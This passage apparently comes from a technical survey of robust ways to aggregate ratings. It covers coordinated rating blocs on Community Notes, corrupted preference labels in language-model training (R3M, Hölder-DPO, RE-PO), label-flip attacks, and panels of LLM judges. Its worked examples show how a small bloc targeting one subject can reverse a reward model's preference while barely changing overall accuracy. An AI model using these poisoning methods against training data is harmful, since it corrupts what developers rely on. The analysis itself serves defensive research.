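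The second attack was closer to coordinated rating by a bloc. Goyal and colleagues formed 100 groups, each made up of people on the same side who had each rated at least 50 notes. Each group gave the lowest rating to highly rated notes from the other side, targeting as many notes as the group had members. The table shows the mean squared change in the targets' standardised quality scores.

| People per group | Basic model | New model | Reduction |
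|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

Squaring exaggerates the improvement. For groups of 40, the typical change in a target's score fell by 22%, from 0.48 to 0.38 standard deviations. The protection was weakest against the smallest groups, whose members each added only ten false ratings to a much longer history of genuine ones.

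### What many items add

On a single item, four sincere ratings of 45 look exactly like the near bloc's ratings. Guo and colleagues study ratings of one item at a time, and note that this prevents them from learning how individual raters behave. Other researchers, working with many items, have weighted raters by how close their ratings are to the consensus, or grouped raters with similar ratings and given larger groups more weight. Favoring larger groups can backfire, because a bloc that outnumbers every group of like-minded honest raters would gain weight.

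A bloc that repeatedly works together can also be detected through its members' correlated errors. Suppose each rater has an independent random error on each item, and bloc members also share a second error with the same variance. The errors of any two members then have a correlation of 0.5, compared with zero for two independent raters. If two people have rated 50 of the same items, a correlation of 0.5 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

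On a large platform, however, some independent raters will agree closely by chance. Ten thousand independent raters form 50 million pairs, and if every pair had 50 items in common, more than 5,000 pairs would reach a correlation of 0.5. Most pairs have far fewer items in common. The people in the Community Notes data rated about 109 notes each, and if they had chosen notes at random, two raters would have shared 0.03 notes on average. Comparing each rater with the overall estimate, as Goyal and colleagues do, is therefore more practical than comparing each rater with every other. Members of a bloc tend to rate the same items, though, so an unusual overlap is itself a reason to look more closely.

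Honest raters with shared views also make similar judgements, so correlated errors do not prove coordination. Community Notes models the main political division as a separate axis, so it does not treat agreement along that axis as evidence of quality or cheating. A single axis cannot cover every shared view. For example, doctors who independently object to the same medical notes would still have correlated errors after the model had accounted for politics.

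A patient bloc can also avoid detection by rating honestly everywhere except on its target. Suppose a member's 50 honest ratings match the quality estimates exactly, one false rating is the exact opposite of the estimate, and all 51 notes are equally far from average quality. Ignoring λ, the formula gives ρ = (50 − 1)/(50 + 1) ≈ 0.96. With ten false ratings instead of one, ρ would be about 0.67. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that any reputation score gives people a reason to manipulate it, and suggest giving recent behaviour more weight as a possible extension.

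On the example panel, giving the near bloc half weight would raise the mean from 62.0 to 65.4. With a weight of 0.96 the mean would be 62.2, so a bloc that had behaved well until then would keep almost all of its effect. Tournesol's limit does not depend on past behaviour, so four fully trusted contributors can directly move a video's score, before its conversion for display, by at most 0.4. But the same limit applies to four honest contributors who discover an excellent video.

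## 2024 to 2026: corrupted preference labels in language model training

Tournesol and Community Notes record which user gave each rating. Datasets for training language models often record which of two answers someone preferred but not who chose it, and many pairs have only one label. A label can then look wrong only when compared with what the model has learned from other pairs.

### What counts as an outlier

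A label's margin, g, is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model gives the label a probability of σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)).

Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can only reveal differences between scores, since adding 10 to every score would leave all the margins unchanged. They also show that if a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting the model is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

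Training minimises the sum of −log σ(g) over all labels, where g is a label's margin and σ(g) is its fitted probability. Each label has a pull of 1 − σ(g) on its margin, which is the size of the loss's slope. The pull is 0.01 for a label with a fitted probability of 99% and 0.99 for one with a probability of 1%. Outliers, which are labels that the fitted scores make very unlikely, therefore have the strongest pull.

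Like Huber's estimator, ordinary preference training limits the pull of any one data point, in this case to at most 1. But a label that contradicts the scores can still have 99 times the pull of one that agrees with them.

### Error terms and the Huber loss

The Huber loss can also be derived by giving every rating its own error term, δ, and charging a penalty for using it. For a rating u scale units from the estimate, choose δ to minimise

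(u − δ)²/2 + k|δ|.

- If |u| ≤ k, the penalty costs more than the error term saves, so δ = 0 and the loss is u²/2.
- If |u| > k, the best δ has size |u| − k and the same sign as u. The loss is then k²/2 + k(|u| − k) = k|u| − k²/2.

This is exactly the Huber loss. In the example panel with the honest scale, the Huber estimate was 66.004 and the cap was 6.98 points, so each rating of 20 in the far bloc gets an error term of −39.02 points. Subtracting that term from the rating gives 59.02, which matches the earlier Winsorized rating apart from rounding.

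Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, applied the same idea to preference labels. Their method, R3M, adds an error term to each margin and minimises

−log σ(g + δ) + λ|δ|

for each label. The slope in δ is zero when 1 − σ(g + δ) = λ, so

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − g, 0).

If the label's probability σ(g) is at least 1 − λ, then δ = 0 and the loss is the ordinary one. Below that probability, the loss is linear in the margin g, with slope −λ. The size of the gradient with respect to g is therefore 1 − σ(g) or λ, whichever is smaller. With λ = 0.5, labels with probabilities of 1% and 0.0001% both have a gradient of size 0.5. As with Huber's estimator, the loss is convex in g, and a wrong label's influence does not shrink as the label becomes less probable.

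R3M adds little computation because each training step computes δ from the formula before updating the reward model as usual. Later work also drew on robust statistics, and *PORT* (2026) lists a Winsorized method among recent ways to train on noisy preferences.

### R3M's guarantee

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound for a finite set of prompts and answers, each with its own score. If s of the n labels have non-zero true error terms, all of limited size, the average squared error of the fitted margins is at most a constant times

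(s + number of scores)/n.

As long as s is no larger than the number of scores, the error shrinks as fast as it would with clean data. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, however, s grows with n and the error bound stops shrinking.

The theorem's bound also applies to ordinary maximum likelihood, so it does not show that R3M is better. The theorem sets λ = 1/n in an objective that averages the loss over the n labels but does not average the penalty. This is equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula for a single label. At that value every fitted error term is zero, which makes R3M the same as ordinary maximum likelihood.

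It also averages over the whole dataset. If 1% of the pairs concern one subject and all their margins are wrong by 3, that subject adds only 0.09 to the average squared error.

### R3M's experiments

Bukharin and colleagues first trained simulated robots on artificial preference labels. In the hardest test, they flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest true reward differences. The table gives the average return as a fraction of the return from training on the true reward, with the ordinary loss first and R3M second in each pair of numbers. The shares of flipped labels are calculated from the published formula and the stated rate of 6.25% in the mildest case.

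| Robot | 6.25% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine cases, but neither method learned much with a quarter of the labels flipped. Many of the differences were also smaller than the variation between runs. R3M gained more when mistakes were more likely on close pairs. For example, at a medium noise level, Ant's return rose from 0.67 to 0.85.

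They then trained Llama-2 7B on existing human preferences and used Claude 3 Sonnet to compare the model's answers with those it gave before this training. R3M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. With 800 test prompts per task, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gains are plausible but not conclusive. Training a model, removing doubtful pairs and training again did slightly better on summaries, at 62.6%, but took twice as much computation.

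R3M gives a label a positive error term whenever the label's fitted probability is below 1 − λ, so the number of such labels depends on λ and does not measure the share of wrong labels. It gave positive error terms to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that both datasets contain noisy preferences. Claude 3's judgments also differed more often from the labels with positive error terms than from the other labels.

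### Do earlier losses redescend?

The language experiments with R3M used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model without a separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's score as

β log(probability under the trained model / probability under a fixed reference model),

where β is a constant. The margin g is the difference between the two answers' scores, and the standard loss is again −log σ(g).

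Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, use the influence function to study how a small share of flipped labels changes the trained model. They call a loss redescending if a flipped label's influence falls to zero as the model's probability that the label is correct approaches zero. They report a proof that DPO and four of its variants lack this property.

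For most of these losses, the explanation is how much weight a label gets in the gradient as the model finds that label less probable. In DPO, this weight approaches 1. Conservative DPO assumes that a share c of labels is wrong and softens all labels accordingly, which lowers the limit to 1 − c. R-DPO corrects the average loss for a known flip rate c, which raises the limit to (1 − c)/(1 − 2c). IPO uses a squared loss, so the weight has no limit.

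The result is doubtful for the fourth variant, Dr. DPO. Fujisawa and colleagues give its loss as −β′ log E[σ(g)^(1/β′)], where E is the average over the data and β′ a positive constant. Minimising this is the same as maximising the average of σ(g)^(1/β′), so a label's pull is proportional to

σ(g)^(1/β′) × (1 − σ(g)).

This falls to zero for very improbable labels. By the printed formula, Dr. DPO therefore redescends.

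### The Hölder-DPO loss

Fujisawa and colleagues' own method, Hölder-DPO, changes how training measures the difference between the observed labels and the model. DPO minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which uses the logarithm of each label's probability. As the probability approaches zero, the logarithm goes to minus infinity, so an improbable label is very costly. The Hölder divergence is a broader family that can use powers of the probability instead. The version they recommend gives a label with probability σ the loss

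−(1 + γ)σ^γ + γσ^(1+γ),

where γ is a positive tuning constant. Differentiating gives a pull of γ(1 + γ)σ^γ(1 − σ)² on the margin. With the default, γ = 2, this is 6σ²(1 − σ)².

| Label's probability under the model | Pull in DPO | Pull in R3M, λ = 0.5 | Pull in Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
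| 1% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.0006 |

Hölder-DPO nearly removes the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model. Labels on close pairs have the most influence, whether they are right or wrong. The biweight has a similar weakness, since the near bloc moved it much more than the far bloc did.

### Estimating the share of wrong labels

Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are wrong. If it has learned only from the correct labels, it should match the data after multiplying the model by the share of correct labels. Fujisawa and colleagues' estimate of that share simplifies to

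mean(σ) × mean(σ^γ) / mean(σ^(1+γ)),

with the means taken over all labels. If the model gives 80% of labels a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0, the result is 0.8. The estimated share of wrong labels is then 20%, and the method flags the 20% with the lowest probabilities.

The formula also counts uncertainty as error. Suppose half the labels have a probability of 1 and the other half compare answers of equal quality, so their probability is 0.5. With γ = 2, the formula estimates that 17% of labels are wrong, although none need be mistakes.

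In a controlled test, Fujisawa and colleagues trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied 10,000 correct training labels, and the team then flipped 10% to 40% of them at random. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than the other methods at every flip rate. Its estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to 20% but levelled off above that. The next table shows results with 40% of labels flipped, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

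| γ | Average reward | Estimated share wrong | Flagged labels that were wrong | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The estimate ranges from 24% to 44% depending on γ, and users who don't know the true share cannot tell which γ to choose. The test also left out pairs with nearly equal sentiment scores, making flipped labels easier to recognise.

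Detection of flipped pairs was almost perfect on Golden HH, a cleaned dialogue dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. This is also an easy case, because recognising GPT-4's style may be enough to find the flipped pairs. On a multilingual dataset with 40% of labels flipped, the 12-billion-parameter NeMo model reached a win rate, as judged by GPT-4, of 64.7% with Hölder-DPO, 62.0% with Dr. DPO and 60.2% with DPO.

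Fujisawa and colleagues then applied Hölder-DPO to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. With no labels artificially flipped, the method estimated that about 25% were wrong. R3M had given positive error terms to only 1.2% of the labels in the same dataset. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between the researchers and annotators who worked on HH-RLHF. If both groups erred independently at the same rate, that rate would be 24.5%, close to the Hölder-DPO estimate.

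But both calculations treat disagreement as error. Fujisawa and colleagues often found that the flagged examples were harmful requests where both answers provided the information instead of refusing. Careful raters could easily disagree about which answer is better. Even so, removing the flagged pairs improved every method they tried, and DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data.

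### Does the initial model matter?

Hölder-DPO's loss is not convex in the margin, so the result can depend on where training starts, as with other redescending estimators. When DPO training starts from the reference model, every score and margin is zero regardless of that model's quality, so all labels initially have the same influence.

This starting point is often safe. If many people label a single pair and γ = 2, training moves towards the majority's answer from any starting point. With a larger γ, the direction can depend on the starting point. For example, if 70% of the labels are right and γ = 4, a model moves towards the wrong answer if it initially gives the right answer a probability below 40%. With γ = 8, the threshold is 46%.

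Because pairs share the model's parameters in practice, training from a neutral start can fail even with γ = 2. Suppose the margin is one parameter, θ, times the difference between two answers in a single feature. Seventy correct labels favour an answer with 1 unit more of the feature, and thirty wrong labels favour an answer with 3 units less. Training that starts at θ = 0 ends at −0.25, where the model ranks every pair incorrectly. If θ starts above 0.25, it keeps rising and the model ranks every pair correctly.

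Fujisawa and colleagues vary the base model and the random seed, but their main experiments never start from a model already trained on wrong labels, so these experiments do not establish how much Hölder-DPO depends on its starting point.

### Weighting labels by their probability of being correct

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is correct. They first called the method Robust Preference Optimization. Each annotator has a reliability η, the probability that their label matches the true preference. If p is the probability that the current model gives the label, RE-PO repeats two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation:

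1. Compute the probability that the label is correct, w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
2. Train the model with weight w on the label and 1 − w on its opposite, and set each annotator's η to the average w of their labels.

In practice, the program updates the model and the reliabilities after each small batch.

With η = 0.9, a label with p = 0.5 gets w = 0.9, and one with p = 0.01 gets w = 0.08. The pull on the margin is w − p, which is 0.40 for the first label and 0.07 for the second. If η stays fixed, the pull approaches zero as p does, so RE-PO also redescends. If η falls below one half, the pull reverses and the model learns the opposite of what the annotator chose.

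Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true reliabilities if the model already matches the true preferences. During training it doesn't yet match them, and a model that agrees with wrong labels will give those labels high weights. The results also depend on the starting reliability. With a starting value of 0.9, RE-PO raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 28.5% with DPO alone to 35.5%. With starting values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the win rate reached only about 31%.

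The data for these main results did not identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one person. In a separate test with two simulated annotators, it correctly tracked one annotator's falling reliability as more noise was added to that annotator's labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) criticises RE-PO for treating every label as either correct or reversed, and adds a third possibility, that the pair does not show which answer is better.

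### Theory for deliberate corruption

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes much less about the errors. An attacker can inspect the dataset and change up to a share ε of its entries in any way, including the answers. The algorithm needs ε as an input.

To estimate the rewards, the algorithm repeatedly keeps the fraction 1 − ε of labels that are most probable under the current model and refits the model to them, much as in least trimmed squares. All parameters start at zero, which gives every label a probability of one half, so the first choice of labels to drop is arbitrary. Mandal and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches an approximate stationary point, which may not be the best fit.

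The guarantee for the final policy depends on how well the data cover the possible differences between answers. With good coverage in every direction, the loss in expected reward is roughly proportional to ε, the fraction of corrupted data. With weaker coverage, the bounds grow with the square root or the fourth root of ε. Under the fourth-root bound, halving the guaranteed loss requires reducing ε by a factor of sixteen.

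These bounds are too loose to use at the size of a language model. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. For single answers and ε = 1%, this makes the square-root bound about 26,000 before constants, while the theory's assumptions already limit the loss to 128.

### Random flips and a bloc on one subject

Most experiments on wrong labels flip them at random. *ROPO* (2024) calls this the standard assumption, and *SquareχPO* (2025) notes that random flips at a known rate are a weaker form of corruption than Huber's. If a share P of honest raters prefer answer A and each label flips with probability c, the observed share is

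c + (1 − 2c)P.

If the true preference share P is above one half, the observed share also stays above one half for any flip rate c below one half. Random flips therefore weaken the observed preference but do not change which answer is ahead, and more data reduces the remaining error. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) proves an error bound for this case that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

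A bloc of coordinated raters can reverse the majority preference in the labels on one subject by targeting it. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern that subject, and 80% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B. If the bloc labels 1,000 of these comparisons and always chooses B, A's share falls to 40%, even though the bloc controls only 1% of the dataset. Flipping 1% of all labels at random would lower A's share only to 79.4%.

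The next table shows the probability that each method gives to A if the model can learn this subject separately from the others.

| Method | Honest labels only | 1% random flips | Bloc with 1% of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 80% | 79% | 40% |
| R3M, λ = 0.5 | 88% | 87% | 33% |
| RE-PO, η = 0.9 | 88% | 87% | 38% |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% | Approaches 0% |

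All three robust methods do worse than ordinary training against the bloc. They discount labels that disagree with the fitted scores, and on this subject the bloc influences those scores more than the honest raters do. Because RE-PO uses a single η for each rater, it also rates as reliable someone who labels 90% of pairs honestly and the other 10% dishonestly.

Labels on other subjects can help if the same features make an answer good in every subject. For example, a model that has learned from those labels to prefer accurate answers may give the bloc's labels a low probability. Labels on other subjects are less likely to help if the bloc promotes a product or opinion that appears only in its target subject.

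*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the content of the pair, which is closer to how a bloc behaves. But, as with slider scores, we cannot tell from the labels on a given subject alone whether a 40% share for A reflects honest opinion or a bloc.

Wu's experiments on HH-RLHF confirm that the harm from flipped labels depends on which ones are flipped as well as how many. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, flipping the closest pairs reversed the reward model's preference in 40% of cases, while flipping the clearest pairs reversed it in 23%. In Bukharin and colleagues' robot tests, flipping the clearest quarter of pairs was enough to ruin training, so the most harmful kind of error seems to depend on the task. Neither study targeted labels on a particular subject.

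Two papers from 2026 consider deliberate attacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a defense against an attacker who chooses a limited number of labels to flip. It describes earlier robust methods for fixed datasets as addressing random noise, including the method of Mandal and colleagues, although their model allows a deliberate attacker. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies an attacker who can flip labels up to a fixed total and sees each correct label before deciding whether to flip it.

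Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such attacks. Wu found that flipping 10% of labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. In the example with 100,000 comparisons, the bloc would lower agreement with honest raters from 80% to 20% on its subject but by only 1.2 percentage points overall. A useful experiment would flip labels on one subject and report accuracy on that subject separately.

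## 2025 to 2026: panels that score model outputs, and raters who honestly disagree

Human evaluation is too slow to keep up with the development of language models, so developers often use other language models, called judges, to score the outputs. Because every judge has its own biases, some developers average the scores of several, as in PoLL (Panel of LLM Evaluators), a 2024 method. The average has the same weakness here as in a panel of people. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a workshop paper from Amazon Web Services, keeps the panel but replaces the mean with the geometric median.

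### The geometric median

A judge usually scores an answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, so its rating is a list of numbers. The geometric median is the list z that minimises

Σ‖yᵢ − z‖,

where yᵢ is the list from judge i and ‖yᵢ − z‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists, treated as points in space. With a single attribute, this is the ordinary median.

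RoPoLL finds the geometric median with the same reweighting algorithm as Huber's estimator, starting from the mean of all the judges' scores. Each judge's weight is 1 divided by the distance from its score to the current estimate, with a small minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero. Since weight times distance is 1, every judge pulls equally hard on the estimate, however far away its score is. The total distance is convex, so starting from the mean does no harm.

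Acharya and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two attributes scored from 0 to 5. The true scores are (2.5, 2.5), and a faulty judge gives (0, 5). Suppose two other judges give (2, 2) and (3, 3).

| Method | Estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1.67, 3.33) | 1.18 |
| Separate median for each attribute | (2, 3) | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | (2.21, 2.79) | 0.41 |

The separate medians also resist the faulty judge, but less well, because they ignore how the two attributes vary together.

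### What the error bound guarantees

The main theorem in *ROPOLL* assumes that a share e of the scores is bad on average and that the honest judges' errors are independent, centred on the truth and no more spread out than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For N judges and d attributes, the distance between the geometric median and the truth is then at most

(1 − e − b)/√(1 − 2e − 2b) × σ(3.6√d + √(8 log(2(1 − e)/b)))

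with probability at least 1 − exp(−Nb²/2). The user can choose any b between 0 and ½ − e.

The proof has two steps. First, with the stated probability, at least a share 1 − e − b of the judges is within a certain radius of the truth. This radius is the second factor in the bound. Second, if more than half of a set of points lies within that radius of some location, the geometric median cannot be much further from that location, wherever the other points are, and the first factor limits how much further it can be.

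The theorem guarantees very little for a panel of three, the size that Acharya and colleagues recommend. Even with no bad scores, b must be below ½, so the guarantee holds with a probability of at most 31%. At 30% contamination, that limit falls to 6%. Raising the probability to 95% with b = 0.1 would take about 600 judges, and the bound would then be 16.9σ for five attributes. On a scale from 0 to 4, no two lists of five scores are more than 8.9 apart, so the bound is uninformative unless σ is below about half a point.

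A second version allows for judges who tend to be wrong on the same answers. It replaces the probability with 1 − 1/(b²M), where M is the panel's effective number of independent judges. Since b is below ½, this is positive only if M is greater than 4. Acharya and colleagues estimate M at 1.45 to 1.58 for three judges. With the correlations they measured, M could never exceed 2.2 however many judges joined, so the second version guarantees nothing for these judges.

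### Thirteen judges and four kinds of corruption

The experiments give better evidence. Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 openly available models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, and formed four panels of three models each. They used three benchmarks. HelpSteer 2 has 1,000 answers that people rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and UltraFeedback has 1,000 answers that GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes. They also took 100 multilingual comparisons from HelpSteer 3, each with a single preference score from −4 to 4.

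They then replaced up to half of the individual scores with bad ones of four kinds.

| Kind of corruption | Replacement scores | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every attribute | Similar, within 0.3 points |
| Inverted | The top of the scale minus the true score | Similar, within 0.3 points |
| Random extremes | The lowest or highest score on each attribute, at random | Better at every rate from 10% up |
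| Far outliers | The true score plus 10, plus a heavy-tailed random number | Error 10 to 1,000 times smaller |

When the researchers replaced 30% of the scores on HelpSteer 2 with random extreme values, a panel of judges with 38 billion parameters in total had a root-mean-square error of 1.18 when its scores were combined with the geometric median, and about 1.45 with the mean. The largest single judge, Mistral-Large-3 with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55, but only because the researchers had corrupted 30% of its scores too. Without corruption, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher.

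### Scores outside the scale

Acharya and colleagues also claim that any contamination can give the mean an unlimited bias, however large the panel. Their proof moves one bad judge's average score further away as the panel grows, which no judge can do on a fixed scale. If 30% of the scores on a scale from 0 to 4 are bad, they can shift the mean by at most 1.2 points on each attribute, which is still a serious error. They themselves note that the program that reads the judges' replies produces scores within a fixed range.

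The most dramatic results come from allowing scores outside the 0-to-4 scale. With 40% far outliers on HelpSteer 2, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's about 9.2. Both estimates are useless, since any guess within the scale would be off by at most 4. The geometric median does so badly because, at that outlier rate, 35% of three-judge panels have at least two bad scores. Clipping every score to the scale before combining them would have kept both errors at 4 or less.

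### When two of three judges are bad

The results for zeros also follow from the size of the panel. Suppose that honest judges are exactly right, that every bad score is the same distance D from the truth, and that each judge is bad with probability r. One bad judge moves the mean by D/3 and the median not at all. Two bad judges move the mean by 2D/3 and the median by the full D. The mean squared errors, as a fraction of D², are

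(r + 2r²)/3 for the mean, and 3r² − 2r³ for the median.

The median has a smaller root-mean-square error than the mean only when r is below one sixth. At r = 30%, that error is 0.40D for the mean and 0.46D for the median. The median is still exactly right more often and has a lower average absolute error (0.22D against 0.30D), but squaring gives more weight to its occasional complete failures. The same results hold for the geometric median, because when two judges give identical lists, it returns that list whatever the third judge gives.

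Random extremes are easier to resist because two faulty judges rarely choose the same combination. Five attributes give 32 possible combinations, so they agree on all five only about 3% of the time. RoPoLL therefore works best against scattered outliers and breaks down when two judges fail in the same way.

Zeros are also the most likely failure in practice, because the program records a 0 when it cannot read a judge's reply. On average, this happened in 0.6% of cases on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, where the rate for the smallest model was 33%. But the program can detect these failures, so it could treat the scores as missing, and no robust estimator would be needed.

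### Errors that judges share

No aggregation rule can remove an error that most of the panel makes. On UltraFeedback, 12 of the 13 judges rated honesty higher on average than GPT-4 had, and the median judge was 0.42 points higher. Nearly every panel drawn from this pool would share that bias, although GPT-4 may instead have been too strict.

The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.49 on the two HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. From these figures, Acharya and colleagues calculate that adding judges after the third brings little benefit. But correlation between scores does not measure shared error, since two perfect judges would have a correlation of 1 and no errors. The paper also reports a better measure, which is whether judges miss the reference score by a wide margin on the same answers. The correlation between these large errors was between 0.45 and 0.53 on HelpSteer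 2 and UltraFeedback, so the judges share many of them, unless the reference scores for those answers are wrong.

### What carries over to human raters

If people give each answer a single score, RoPoLL is just the median, and the example panel gets 67 with either bloc. It offers something new only when raters score several attributes, but a bloc can then exploit how RoPoLL combines the scores.

Suppose a tenth of a large panel is bad, and the honest raters' errors on five attributes are independent and normal with the same standard deviation. If the bad raters score too low on all five, the geometric median is 0.26 standard deviations from the truth, compared with 0.31 for five separate medians. If they score too low only on the fifth attribute and match the honest centre on the other four, the geometric median still moves by 0.26, all of it on the fifth attribute, while the separate median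 for that attribute moves by only 0.14. This happens because each rater pulls the geometric median with the same total strength, which honest raters spread over five attributes and bad raters can concentrate on one. A study that expects people to target one attribute, such as safety, should therefore take a separate median for it.

The experiments also corrupted each score independently, whereas coordinated raters can make sure that two of them rate the same item.

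### Malicious evaluators

In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) at the company DGrid AI tested deliberate attacks. They study networks in which independent operators are paid to run language models, and other operators run small scoring models that determine the payment. The simulation drew three of the five scoring models, or evaluators, at random for each answer.

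With no attack, the median was clearly better than the mean. One evaluator's scores had a correlation of −0.49 with the quality measure, so it tended to score worse answers higher. The mean of all five evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.58 with quality, and the median had a correlation of 0.75, about as high as the best single evaluator's.

Tian and colleagues then made four of the five evaluators malicious. The table shows the average change in the payments that the scores produced.

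| Attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Mean weighted by trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large distortions | −2.2% | −0.8% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| All attackers lower their scores | −52.1% | −57.2% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| All attackers raise their scores | +39.3% | +44.9% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

Coordinated low scores did the most damage under every rule, and more under the median than under the mean. The median could not have helped, because any three evaluators drawn from these five include at least two attackers. The mean did slightly better because it still counted the one honest evaluator's score when that evaluator was drawn. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the median needs an honest majority. With three scores, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest and keeps only the middle one, so its results are identical to the median's.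 The payment formula also adds a penalty for low quality, which makes the damage from low scores look larger.

Weighting evaluators by trust made almost no difference. The system raised an evaluator's weight whenever its score was within 5 points of the combined score on a 10-point scale. Even the evaluator that preferred worse answers was only 2.1 points from the combined score on average. Most weights could therefore rise to the maximum, and when all weights are equal, the weighted mean is the same as the plain mean.

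### Learning how to combine judges

Another approach is to learn from human ratings how much weight to give each judge. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, had ten judges score 2,000 answers, each judge on a different quality. They trained models to predict an overall score from the ten judges' scores. The overall scores came from 14 characters simulated by a language model, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, so the results are only indirect evidence about human raters.

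The best trained model explained 58% of the variation in these scores, compared with 50% for the judges' plain average and 35% for the best single judge. To test robustness, Sprejer and colleagues corrupted some of the simulated people's scores in three ways. Random noise of up to 3 points did little harm, and the trained models still explained over 50% of the variation with 30% of the scores affected. Raters who always scored too high or too low did more damage, and raters who squeezed their scores into the range from 2 to 8 did the most. With half of the raters biased, the share of variation explained fell below 40%.

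The training method explains part of this pattern. The models minimised squared error, so they learned the average score people give to each kind of answer. Averaging cancels random errors but not a shared bias. But if every answer's predicted score is 1 point too high, the answers are still in the right order. A study that only ranks answers would therefore lose less than these percentages suggest, and standardising each rater's scores could remove much of the bias.

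In a further test, the same kind of model explained 70% of the variation when it predicted the average score of all 14 characters instead of the score of one chosen at random. Much of the apparent prediction error was therefore disagreement between characters with different tastes.

### Harm ratings from inconsistent raters

Real people disagree too, and it can be hard to tell a different opinion from a careless answer. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this in PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100 mentioned earlier. They compared the ratings each person gave to pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and in 16.7% of these cases the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

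In these ratings, less consistent people gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the least consistent changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If those people's errors had been centred on the same score as everyone else's, removing them would have made the average less precise but not systematically higher or lower.

The consistent raters were not necessarily right, because people who rate almost everything as very harmful have little room to be inconsistent. For example, someone whose ratings average 90 can give a score of 50 or less to at most a fifth of the prompts. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore favour people who rate almost everything as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as a sign that unstable answers make prompts look safer than people with settled views consider them.

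Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency has several causes, which call for different remedies. Some people have no opinion but answer anyway, and their ratings deserve little or no weight. Others form an opinion on the spot, influenced by the wording of the question. Some misunderstand the task, and others hold a genuine view that differs from other people's. In 44 cases where someone in the PRISM dataset scored the same exchange very differently, they attributed 25 to having no opinion and 14 to forming one on the spot. Age, politics and other personal traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a study cannot screen for it when recruiting.

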